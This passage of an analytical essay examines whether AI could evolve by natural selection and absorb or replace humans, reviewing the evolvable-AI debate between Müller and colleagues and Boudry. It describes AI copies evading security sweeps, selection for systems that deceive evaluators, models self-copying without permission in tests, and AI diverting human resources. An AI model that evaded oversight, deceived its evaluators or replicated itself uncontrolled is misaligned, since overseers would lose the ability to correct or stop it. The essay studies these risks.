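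They also sort human–AI hybrids by how tightly the two sides are joined, from a robot vacuum cleaner that is only a tool for its owner to future brain implants that would take part in perception and decisions. Even the most tightly joined hybrid could lack heredity. An implant that got every update from its manufacturer could be involved in nearly all of its owner's thinking but pass nothing on to the owner's children.

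### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Give each AI system a score from 0 to 100 for some trait, such as how firmly it urges its user to see a doctor. Suppose that a share *p* of the score of a child's system comes from the system of one parent and the rest comes from a common supplier:

child's score = *p* × parent's score + (1 − *p*) × supplier's score

If two parents' systems differ by 20 points, their children's systems will differ by 20*p* points, so the slope of the line relating children's scores to parents' scores is *p*.

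Let the supplier's score and the population average both start at 50. People whose systems score higher have more children, so the average parent's score is 60 when each parent counts once per child. The difference of 10 points is the selection differential, *S*. The response to selection, meaning the change in the average from one generation to the next, is

*R* = *pS*

If parents' systems were copied exactly, *p* would be 1 and the average would rise by 10 points. If *p* is 0.05, the average rises by half a point.

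Even this half point may not accumulate. If the supplier's score stays at 50, 95 per cent of every child's system pulls back towards 50, and the average never rises by more than *pS*/(1 − *p*), about 0.53 points. The average can keep rising only if the supplier follows its users, for instance by retraining its model to match their average score. The gain after 35 generations would then be 17.5 points, if families' systems kept differing enough for selection to stay equally strong.

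Model releases would change scores far more than selection of this strength. Suppose the supplier releases a new model every six months, and each release moves its score one point up or down at random. A 25-year generation would include 50 releases, with a typical net change of about 7 points. Children's systems would receive 95 per cent of that change, or about 6.7 points, which is more than 13 times the half point that selection produced.

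Nobody has measured *p*, so it could be higher or lower than 0.05. Researchers could estimate it by comparing the behaviour of AI systems within and between families. They would have to allow for shared language, income and country, which can make the systems of parents and children alike even when neither copied the other. The example is an objection to the claim that this kind of selection is already under way. Rainey's proposed law would work by raising *p*, and the example doesn't show what would happen if a society passed it.

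### The problem of time

Even with exact copying, time would be a problem. The red and green bacteria in Rainey's report went through 35 cycles in 70 days. Thirty-five human generations, at 25 to 26 years each, take roughly 900 years. If a new AI version were released every six months, a family's AI would have to keep its inherited character through about 1,800 updates in that time.

Human genes can adapt only to features of AI that stay much the same for many generations. A particular way of giving advice might last five years, which is far too short. Help with memory or navigation might remain widely available for centuries, which could slowly relax selection on human abilities. But help equally available to everyone is part of the environment that all families share, like a reliable food supply.

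The objection is weaker if selection is very strong or if a few generations are enough. It also does not limit how fast AI could evolve by itself, since AI lineages that copied themselves could go through thousands of generations in one human generation. Nearly all the evolution would then happen in AI, and people would adapt to it mainly by learning, as they do now.

### Would firms come closer?

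Firms could avoid much of this delay. Few firms today produce new firms like themselves, but they might come closer than families to meeting the conditions if AI agents made them cheap to copy, as Schönfeldt and Rainey both suggest.

Extending the invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose each firm founds another every year, 60 per cent of some trait passes to the new firm, and the selection differential is again 10 points. The average trait then changes by 6 points a year. In the family example it changed by half a point in 25 years, or 0.02 points a year, so the firms would respond to selection 300 times as fast.

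Central supply would also limit how much firms differ. If they all rented the same few models, their agents would differ only in the instructions, records and routines that each firm had added. Those additions could still matter a great deal, because two firms using the same model may set prices or choose staff very differently. A bigger difficulty may be that firms imitate their rivals and hire each other's employees, so a useful routine could spread through an industry without following any line of descent.

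To test whether firms had begun to evolve in this way, researchers would need records of which firm founded which and which agents each new firm received. They could then check whether new firms resemble their parents more than they resemble other firms in the same industry that use the same models. The new firms would have to be free to change their routines, unlike branches under a head office. The resemblance would also have to persist when the new firms founded others, and the inherited traits would have to affect how many firms each one founded. Researchers would learn the most by comparing new firms that start with copies of their parents' agents with new firms from the same parents that start without them.

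To find out whether employees had become parts of such firms, researchers would also have to track whether people who leave can still find other work and support a family.

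## AI that evolves apart from humans

AI could also evolve without human partners. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI may soon become a new evolving population, which would compete with people instead of absorbing them. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement about the paper from his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which such AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

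Evolvable AI could harm people without being more intelligent than they are. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. The AI would not have to be hostile either. People and AI systems use some of the same resources, such as electricity, so a population of AI systems that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

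In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the related argument that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because AI systems differ, some features are more likely than others to reappear in later systems, and some systems succeed where others fail. Selection usually produces selfish creatures, and Hendrycks expects competition to have the same effect on AI. He predicts that companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to deceive people and seek power. Müller and colleagues cite Hendrycks in support. But in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, their main critic, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, points out that they say only that AI is getting close to such evolution, not that it has begun.

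### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios in which AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as when a company tests 100 versions of an agent and keeps the ten that fix the most bugs. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. For example, if a program copied itself onto every computer it could reach, the versions that reached the most computers would become the most common, even if no one wanted them to.

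They think ecosystems are a much more dangerous setting than breeding, but that breeding could go wrong too. Breeding cows to give more milk hasn't made them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Müller and colleagues say, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that such breeding closes "the very gap that enables human control".

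Boudry replies that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are as easy to control as ever. This is a fair point about motives, but chess is a poor test of control because skill at chess is useless outside the game. When developers select agents for finding flaws in software, the agents get better at something that would help them escape, even if they have no tendency to try.

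### How control selects for escape

Widespread antibiotic use promotes resistance because resistant bacteria survive and multiply. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI to similarly select for the ability to evade control, because the AI systems that evade it will leave the most copies.

An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading across the Internet, and one in 1,000 has a variation that helps it hide. Security teams regularly run sweeps, each of which deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. Between sweeps, each survivor turns into ten copies like itself.

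| | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sweep | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After the first sweep | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| After the second sweep | 999 | 2,500 | 71% |
| After the third sweep | 100 | 12,500 | 99% |

The total falls from a million to about 10,500 after the first sweep and 3,500 after the second, so the policy seems to be working. After the third sweep, there are more copies than after the first, and nearly all are evasive.

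Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The example supports a weaker conclusion. If each sweep deleted 95 per cent of the evasive copies, their share would still rise, but their number would halve with every cycle until none were left. Control has to stop every variant from more than replacing itself, which does not require catching every copy, just as health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. However, new variants may keep appearing while the population shrinks, and one of them may be better at hiding, so control is much more likely to succeed while there are few copies.

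AI might also produce useful variants faster than bacteria do. A copy of an AI system can include everything the original has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strong arms he developed at the forge. AI systems could also improve their own design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum, compares this with the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria. A language model might similarly work out which function it lacked and find code for it on the Internet.

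### Who selects in digital experiments

In Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, small programs copy themselves in a shared memory and compete for space and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray wrote the first program and the rules of the memory, but nobody chose which programs would be copied. Tierra is good evidence that cheating can evolve in very simple software without anyone intending it. But the cheats harmed only other programs and had no way to leave the system.

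Ray started with a program that could already copy itself. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that such programs can also arise from random ones. They filled a computer's memory with short random programs, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result and separated them. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over, although nothing rewarded copying. The researchers had chosen a very simple programming language in which a short string of instructions can copy another. A modern AI model is an enormous file that needs specialised hardware, so it is very unlikely to start copying itself by a similar accident.

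Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, as a sign that AI research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. The machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has a language model write a new version of it. It then tests whether the new version works and does anything interesting. As the agents get better at writing code, they also get better at improving themselves. But Boudry correctly notes that humans chose the tests, which consist of fixing bugs in real software and solving programming exercises. An agent's score on them largely determines whether it produces offspring. The machine therefore automates the work of a breeder, whereas Tierra had no breeder.

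### A market that bred wrong answers

Breeders can get results they did not want, even when they set the rules. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with populations of 20 agents. All used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

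Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it. A language model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor this model had access to the rules of the market, and the agents had no memory or feedback, so none of them could plan to exploit the rules.

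In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. They could make a profit only if they were right more than 80 per cent of the time, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, agents paid no fine for mistakes but paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, so they made a profit only if they wrote fewer than 100 tokens per problem. Their average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent.

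In the second market, agents that worked through a problem step by step wrote more and were right more often, so selection for brevity also removed accuracy, although no rule directly favoured wrong answers. By the end, prompts in this market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, replacing two agents at random in every round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording a prompt tends to make agents more careful even without selection, so some of the improvement in the first market may have come from the rewording. The collapse in the second market is stronger evidence of selection because it went in the opposite direction. In eight of the second market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

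The experiment is far from an ecosystem. The researchers' software did all the copying, and the agents became bad at arithmetic rather than selfish. In a real market, customers who checked the answers would stop paying for them. But many customers cannot check, and most real systems limit or charge for tokens. The result is evidence against assuming that people who control selection will get the traits they want, because they may unknowingly select for others.

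### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. They use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith that places evolving populations on several scales, from marginal to fully Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian population, copying is accurate but not perfect, most changes are small, offspring inherit from only one or two parents, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow without clearly reproducing, as are most computer viruses, which reproduce but do not vary.

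AI development is also a marginal case on several of these scales. Developers constantly borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. They can replace a whole design at once instead of altering it slightly. Above all, they have some understanding of what they are building, and they choose which systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich think the last difference matters most, and illustrate it with dogs. Breeders have favoured meek and obedient dogs for many generations, and people often kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and leave different numbers of offspring, so Lewontin's conditions hold, but the result is the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks therefore cannot infer selfish AI from those conditions alone. The objection succeeds because the prediction of selfishness also depends on selection being blind, meaning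 that no intelligent agent is choosing, and today humans still decide which AI systems to develop and release.

Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Such an animal may still be dangerous, as some fighting dogs are, and an army could likewise breed AI for killing. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree that many generations of competition could then make them selfish and hard to switch off.

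They do not expect market competition to have the same effect. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses than an aircraft and even its developers do not fully understand how it works. But they point out that people bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

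Godfrey-Smith's framework measures how closely a process resembles evolution in the wild, not how dangerous it is. Borrowing between lineages and large leaps in design make AI development less Darwinian, but they are also among the reasons Müller and colleagues expect it to be fast, so both views can be right. Boudry and Friederich even suggest that very advanced AI would plan its own evolution and leave little to blind selection, but such an AI could still be dangerous if people lost control of it.

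### Can breeders select for deception?

An AI system might pretend to be docile so that people would keep it. Boudry and Friederich object that only a system that was already selfish would have a reason to pretend, so the pretence cannot explain where selfishness comes from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

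Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how deception could spread even if no system starts out selfish. In the model, AI systems design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power to give each line. That allocation is the system's fitness. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so fitness need not rise from one generation to the next and can even fall towards zero. It does rise to the highest level the systems can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

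The danger arises when the humans who evaluate AI systems sometimes misjudge them. Suppose each system's fitness is its real ability plus whatever it gains by misleading its evaluators. An honest system with an ability of 8 has a fitness of 8, while a system with an ability of 7 that gains 3 points by hiding its mistakes has a fitness of 10. The misleading system gets more computing power, and so do any successors that also hide their mistakes. In the long run, selection favours both ability and deception, even if the systems have no wish to survive, because evaluators mistakenly reward deception.

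Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people but would not solve the problem Pilgrim and colleagues found. A token count is objective, yet selecting on it still produced agents that were nearly always wrong. A test would have to be hard to fool and measure everything people care about.

### The exchange of July 2026

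Boudry condensed the earlier essay into a commentary, which the *Proceedings* published with a response in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called the estimate of how close it is "overstated".

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues had argued in April that nobody is in charge of AI models that anyone can download, copy and modify. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for attention and a criminal for the ability to attack. In the essay, Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still not blind. Medieval farmers had no central plan for their crops, and dog breeders have bred dogs for many different traits at once. A criminal who breeds harmful AI is also a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims. This is correct as a matter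 of definition, but a person harmed by such a system would not care whether its selection had been blind. Boudry's answer also assumes that people keep control of the copies they release.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, begin with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. As AI becomes more complex, they add, people will be able to judge it only by testing its outward behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Deception would make matters worse by giving AI influence over people, which could help it gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. Some language models have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions, or without permission. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say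 the behaviour makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that people who apply the precautionary principle consider the risks of using a technology but not the risks of doing without it. Excessive caution about nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. Boudry accepts that people who breed AI systems will not see what happens inside them, but says the same was true of dog breeders for thousands of years. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a dog breeder who misses a dangerous trait gets one dangerous dog, while a company that misses one in an AI model may run millions of copies of it.

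Boudry also denies that language models really deceive anyone. In biology, a deceiver or its genes gain something, as when a moth's markings fool a predator and the moth lives to breed. Boudry says that a model in use gains nothing like this, because fooling the user has no effect on its future copies. That may be true of a single conversation, but developers also use tests to decide which version to keep, and a misleading answer can help a version survive if it raises the score. Boudry argues in the earlier essay that developers retrain models that show signs of deceiving people, but they can do this only when they notice the signs. Deception they miss remains, just as the sweeps in the invented example left the copies that were good at hiding.

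The two sides agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and thinks it plausible that some will eventually get loose by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race to follow, not the end of the world. After decades, computer viruses still have not overwhelmed the defenses against them, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

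The comparison with parasites holds only as long as AI needs people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, and today's AI would likewise stop without human labour. But Müller and colleagues worry about competition for resources, and competitors do not depend on their rivals in this way. Boudry mentions that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but does not consider this a close comparison, because feral AI would face domesticated AI working for people. How well this protected people would depend on whether the domesticated AI remained capable and reliable.

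On present evidence, Boudry has the better case about where AI evolution stands, since humans still do most of the selecting. But the tests of self-copying weaken that case because they show that one barrier to an ecosystem is already low. Nobody has yet reported a population of AI systems that persists outside human control and passes on differences that affect how well it spreads.

To find out how close such a population is, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators ask of each AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessment would check whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in those copies, and what causes them to change. It would also check what rewards some variants over others and which computers, networks or institutions they can reach. Developers of powerful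 agents would have to keep records of descent, which would make it possible to tell whether selection was drifting away from what they intended. Their agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

### Does replacement fit the 1995 pattern?

Müller and colleagues draw on the theory of major transitions to suggest that evolvable AI could change "the units and substrates of evolution" and become "Life 2.0". The new substrate would be digital information instead of DNA. The change in units refers to developments such as teams of agents, which make it harder to say what counts as a single AI system. In Open Forum, Brooks adds that new training methods are reorganising how AI systems process information, but doubts that any of these trends yet amounts to a major transition.

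Even if AI replaced people, this would fit the 1995 theory only in part. Heritable information would move to a new medium, as it does in Blackmore's account of a third replicator. But no entity that once reproduced on its own would come to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. People who died out because AI had taken their resources would not have become parts of anything, just as dinosaurs did not become parts of the mammals that flourished after them.

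The replacement of humans by AI is a problem for Szathmáry's account in particular, because every transition on his revised list pairs a new form of inheritance with a new kind of whole, and replacement would supply only the new inheritance. A population of AI systems that lived alongside people or after them would not be a whole made up of people.

The change of medium does not match the earlier cases very well either. When DNA took over from RNA as the carrier of genetic information, it still served cells and their descendants. A self-sustaining AI population would begin a separate line of descent that owed much to human culture but inherited nothing from human bodies. That would be more like a second origin of life than a transition within the existing one. Brooks would still count a new realm of intelligent life as a major transition, which is reasonable if the term covers any sufficiently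 large change in what evolves. It would not be one on the narrower definition, though it could be just as disastrous for people.

AI could undergo a transition in the narrow sense by itself. Suppose agents that once copied themselves separately became so specialised that they could be copied only as a team. If teams varied and produced new teams like themselves, each team would be a new evolutionary individual made entirely of machines.

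Domination is harder to classify than replacement. AI systems that controlled which people had children would be to people roughly what farmers are to cattle. Cattle have lost much of their independence, but they are not parts of the farmer, because the two do not reproduce as a unit. Dominated people would become parts only if particular human families and particular AI lineages reproduced together, as in the partnerships Rainey describes.

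## Whether becoming a part would be bad for people

A biologist can call mitochondria subordinate without thinking that anything bad has happened to them. Whether becoming parts would be bad for people depends on how their lives would feel, how free they would be and what future would follow. An outcome could be good in one of these ways and terrible in another.

Whether becoming a part would be bad for people also depends on what kind of part they became. The whole might need people and control them, it might keep them after they stopped being useful, or AI might replace them.

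### Needed, kept or replaced

People would have some protection if the whole needed them. A firm run mostly by AI agents that still relied on human staff would have to keep them alive, fit to work and willing to turn up. It would not have to make them happy, and it might benefit from limiting their choices. But because the firm needed them, they could bargain for better pay and more freedom by refusing to work.

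People without a function would lose that bargaining power, though their lives might still be pleasant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over where civilisation goes. The loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A generation that lets AI run the economy but could take back control has given up much less than one that could not.

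Tractors and lorries took over the work of horses. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Many of the remaining horses were kept for pleasure riding and probably had easier lives than plough horses, so the average horse may have been better off even as the population collapsed. But people controlled how many foals were born. Humans would be in a similar position only if AI or its owners controlled who had children, or controlled the food and energy needed to raise them.

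Replacement would be the worst outcome for anyone who wants humanity to continue. AI that took people's food would do enormous harm to those alive at the time, whereas a slow fall in births might hurt nobody directly. The value of what came afterwards would depend heavily on whether the AI systems were conscious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of a civilisation that keeps growing after it has optimised consciousness away, a "Disneyland with no children". If the systems were conscious and lived well, some people would see them as worthy successors, but others would still think that something irreplaceable had been lost.

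### What selection does for the parts

Natural selection acting on a whole favours whatever helps the whole reproduce. How the parts fare affects selection only if it affects that reproduction.

In the wild, as Kulveit and colleagues note, an animal often has to be healthy, well fed and free from severe distress to survive and breed, and pain helps it avoid injury. Farming weakens this link between welfare and reproduction, because farmers provide the food and choose which animals breed. An animal in constant pain can have as many offspring as a comfortable one if it yields enough meat, milk or eggs. Breeding for yield also does little to remove the animal's capacity to feel pain.

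By numbers, the chicken is one of the most successful birds ever, with more than 20 billion alive at any time. Yet a chicken bred for meat usually lives about six weeks and grows so fast that many have trouble walking. The parent birds have such large appetites that they would become too heavy to stay healthy and fertile if they ate freely, so farmers restrict their food, and the birds are often hungry.

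Selection on groups can also make the members' lives better. Breeding from the individual hens that lay the most eggs can favour bullies, which do well by injuring the other hens in their cage. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment in which he instead bred from whole cages of related hens. Annual deaths fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to about 9 per cent in the fourth, and the hens laid far more eggs. The hens still lived in cages, but they benefited because injuries had been reducing the group's egg production.

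Selection on firms might likewise reduce bullying at work if bullying made firms less successful, but it would not reduce misery that left a firm's success unchanged. Selection affects the welfare of the people in a firm only through the firm's success. This is less alarming than selection that favoured misery in itself, but it does not guarantee that people would fare well.

The comparison with farm animals is limited because farming is not a transition in individuality. It shows only that a population can be both very large and badly off. People can also describe their suffering, organise and vote, which chickens cannot. The welfare of farm animals depends on whether the people in control care about them. The European Union, for example, has banned the barest cages for laying hens since 2012, although cages make eggs cheaper. The welfare of people who had lost control to AI would similarly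 depend on whether the AI or its owners cared about them, and selection for output would not by itself produce that concern.

### Complexity and contentment

In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of the paper with Rainey, Hochberg calls a union with AI "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions took autonomy from the parts but led to more complex and stable forms of life. The history is right, but it is a poor reason to welcome another transition. Complexity and stability belong to the whole, which can have both while its parts are badly off, as in a well-run prison.

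Rainey writes that life as parts of a human beehive would be "truly horrific when viewed from the stance of currently extant humans". The qualification matters because selection might eventually produce people who did not mind such a life. They could be doing well if welfare consists of pleasant feelings or satisfied desires, but they could be doing badly, however contented they felt, if it also requires choosing how to live. We cannot use evolutionary theory to settle which view of welfare is right. But people alive now would have to decide whether to begin the transition, and they can reasonably judge it by what they value.

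People cannot learn from the history of cells what becoming a part would be like. Most biologists do not think that a skin cell or a mitochondrion feels anything, so neither can be worse off for losing its independence in the way a person can. Agüera y Arcas (2025), whose team at Google found that random programs can start copying themselves, partly disagrees. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, he suggests that even bacteria have a rudimentary experience of their surroundings and their own state, which "we could even call" a basic form of consciousness. If that is right, the ancestor of mitochondria may have had something to lose. But nobody knows how to compare the welfare of a mitochondrion with that of a free bacterium.

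Insect workers are a more serious case. According to the same essay, researchers who study insect behaviour increasingly doubt that insects are mindless robots. If bees can suffer, sentient animals have already become parts of a larger individual. But to learn much from this case, biologists would need to know whether worker honeybees fare better or worse than solitary bees.

### The case for joining

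People already gain a great deal from depending on one another. Someone who cannot grow food, set a broken bone or make a shirt usually lives longer and more comfortably than a hunter-gatherer with many more survival skills. Dependence can also give people more choices, since nobody could spend a lifetime playing the violin unless other people farmed. Losing self-sufficiency therefore does not always mean losing freedom.

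Agüera y Arcas extends this idea to machines. A kidney cannot reproduce by itself, but bodies keep making kidneys. A cochlear implant, which lets some deaf people hear, cannot make another implant, but people and factories make more every year. The astronomer Robert Jastrow wrote in 1981 that humans are "the reproductive organs of the computer". Agüera y Arcas thinks this is incomplete, because machines also help to make machines, and today's large cities could not survive without tractors, trucks and pumps. In his view, humans and technology already belong to one living system whose parts sustain and build each other.

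According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Agüera y Arcas also regards the emergence of societies as a major transition, and attributes the growth of human intelligence to people living together and cooperating. If he is right, joining a larger whole helped make people more intelligent.

All this gives good reason to expect benefits from close ties with AI, but not for every part. In the chicken industry, people, animals and machines also keep one another going, yet the arrangement is bad for the chickens. Agüera y Arcas accepts that new ways of cooperating bring new kinds of manipulation and parasitism. His essay is mainly about whether machines can be intelligent and part of life, and he says little about who would control a combined system.

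The systems theorist Francis Heylighen has long described the Internet and its users as an emerging "global brain". He has argued that closer integration need not be totalitarian and could increase people's freedom and diversity, because control would be spread across the network. This argument is plausible for a network with many independent centres, but less convincing when a few companies supply the AI models that most people use.

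Preston Estep of the Mind First Foundation argues that people should merge with AI because the alternative may be extinction and irrelevance. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) observes that AI companies already protect their systems, improve them and acquire resources for them. As they delegate more of this work to AI, the ability to make decisions about it gradually passes to the AI too. Estep also argues that AI will almost certainly surpass people in nearly everything that gives them fulfilment.

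It is unclear how much of a person would survive the merger. Estep writes that a merged being need not resemble a biological human, and regards today's language models as an early stage of merger because they are built from human communication. But a library is also built from human communication, and it does not keep its writers alive. A merger that preserved only people's ideas would be a form of replacement.

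### Could the whole have a mind?

A whole that could enjoy or suffer would have interests of its own, and these would count morally alongside those of its parts. But a whole would not gain such interests just by becoming an evolutionary individual. An oak tree reproduces and passes on its traits, but few people think it can enjoy or suffer.

Shi points out that an evolutionary individual does not need to have a single mind. A person and an AI would form what Shi calls a cognitive individual only if the person's memories changed the AI's record of past events and that record changed how the person later remembered or reasoned. The person would also have to be able to correct the result. A person and a navigation app do not qualify, even if the person cannot find their way without it. Shi does not claim that a qualifying pair would be conscious, and wants people and institutions to remain responsible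 for what AI does.

*If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) makes a bolder argument about groups. Materialism is the view that people are conscious because the matter they consist of is organised in the right way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent alien squid whose brains are spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light. They talk and philosophise as people do, so a materialist should accept that they are conscious, even though their bodies are not in one piece. He also imagines aliens that behave much like people but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons, which suggests that a conscious being can consist of separate animals. Great intelligence is not necessary either, since most people think that rabbits are conscious. Schwitzgebel concludes that a materialist has no good reason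 to exclude the United States, which consumes resources, builds communication systems and regulates its own pollution.

One could resist the conclusion by holding that nothing conscious can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel replies that you would then lose consciousness if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, even if you behaved exactly as before. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower rule that excludes group consciousness only when the conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the group. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that this rule may not exclude every real group, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it seems designed just to avoid the unwelcome conclusion.

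The argument suggests that a group could have a mind without being an evolutionary individual, and vice versa. Schwitzgebel sees no reason for consciousness to require reproduction, so a single AI system joined to all of humanity might have a mind even though natural selection could not act on it. Families that inherited their AI might evolve as units but have no minds beyond those of their members. The argument falls far short of proving that countries have feelings, and a reader may reasonably take its conclusion as a reason to doubt one of its steps.

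People could suffer as parts of a whole even if the whole were happy. If its happiness conflicted with theirs, their suffering, which they can report, should count for much more than the happiness of a whole that may feel nothing.

### Losing influence without a new individual

What Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment could happen even if people never became parts of a larger individual. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work, which AI could replace.

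In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Most consumers can spend because they earn. If AI did their work, they would stop receiving money unless governments redistributed it, and businesses would have less reason to make what those consumers want.

Similar changes could happen in government and culture. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, and on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated security forces would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to disappear when they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without those communities.

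Fixing one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

People could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. Companies that kept people in charge might lose business to faster rivals. In the milder version, people become richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the extreme version, they cannot afford land or energy, and Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "cattle in an industrial farm".

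If AI disempowered people, they would still have children as they do now, and no AI would need to pass from parent to child. The lack of heredity in current human–AI relationships is therefore good evidence against a transition in individuality, but not evidence against disempowerment.

Close human–AI partnerships could still speed up the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work expresses different values than the work of people without AI, an increasing share of important work could drift away from what people value.

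### When does dependence protect people?

An evolutionary model can make this worry more precise by showing when AI that helps people would spread. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, assume that helping uses resources an AI system could have used to copy itself. If all AI lineages benefit equally from a thriving human population, those that do not help will outcompete those that do. Helping can spread if it brings a lineage a benefit its rivals do not get.

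AIs could benefit from helping people because people can repair them. Copies of the same AI share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them. If people prefer to restore copies that have helped them, helping people improves a copy's chance of recovering from such a fault.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that normal periods alternate with faults that hit every copy in a lineage. In a normal period, a helpful copy leaves one copy and a self-directed copy leaves three. After a fault, people restore only the helpful copies, and each of them leaves two. A lineage that never helps triples in a normal period and is wiped out by the next fault. One that always helps doubles over the two periods. A lineage in which each copy has a 75 per cent chance of being helpful does best, because it grows by a factor of 1.5 in each period, or 2.25 overall.

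Now suppose that AI systems learn to repair themselves, so that every copy, helpful or not, leaves one extra copy after a fault. The most successful lineage then helps only half the time. With three extra copies, it never helps. If people needed AI to help at least 60 per cent of the time to keep their population from shrinking, it would already be shrinking with one extra copy.

Lo and Zhao reach the same general conclusions in their full model. Dependence on people favours helpful AI only if people can also tell which systems have helped. Checking takes effort but benefits everybody, so people may leave it to others until too few do it. A growing AI population can also spread limited human help too thinly. If human judges are easy to fool, strict penalties may favour systems that only appear helpful.

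The model also has a more hopeful result. If AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population weakens AI too, and under the model's assumptions AI cannot drive people to extinction. These are conditional results from a simplified model and do not predict what will happen, but they identify things worth watching, such as how well AI can maintain itself and whether people reward the systems that really help them.

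### The charge of false inevitability

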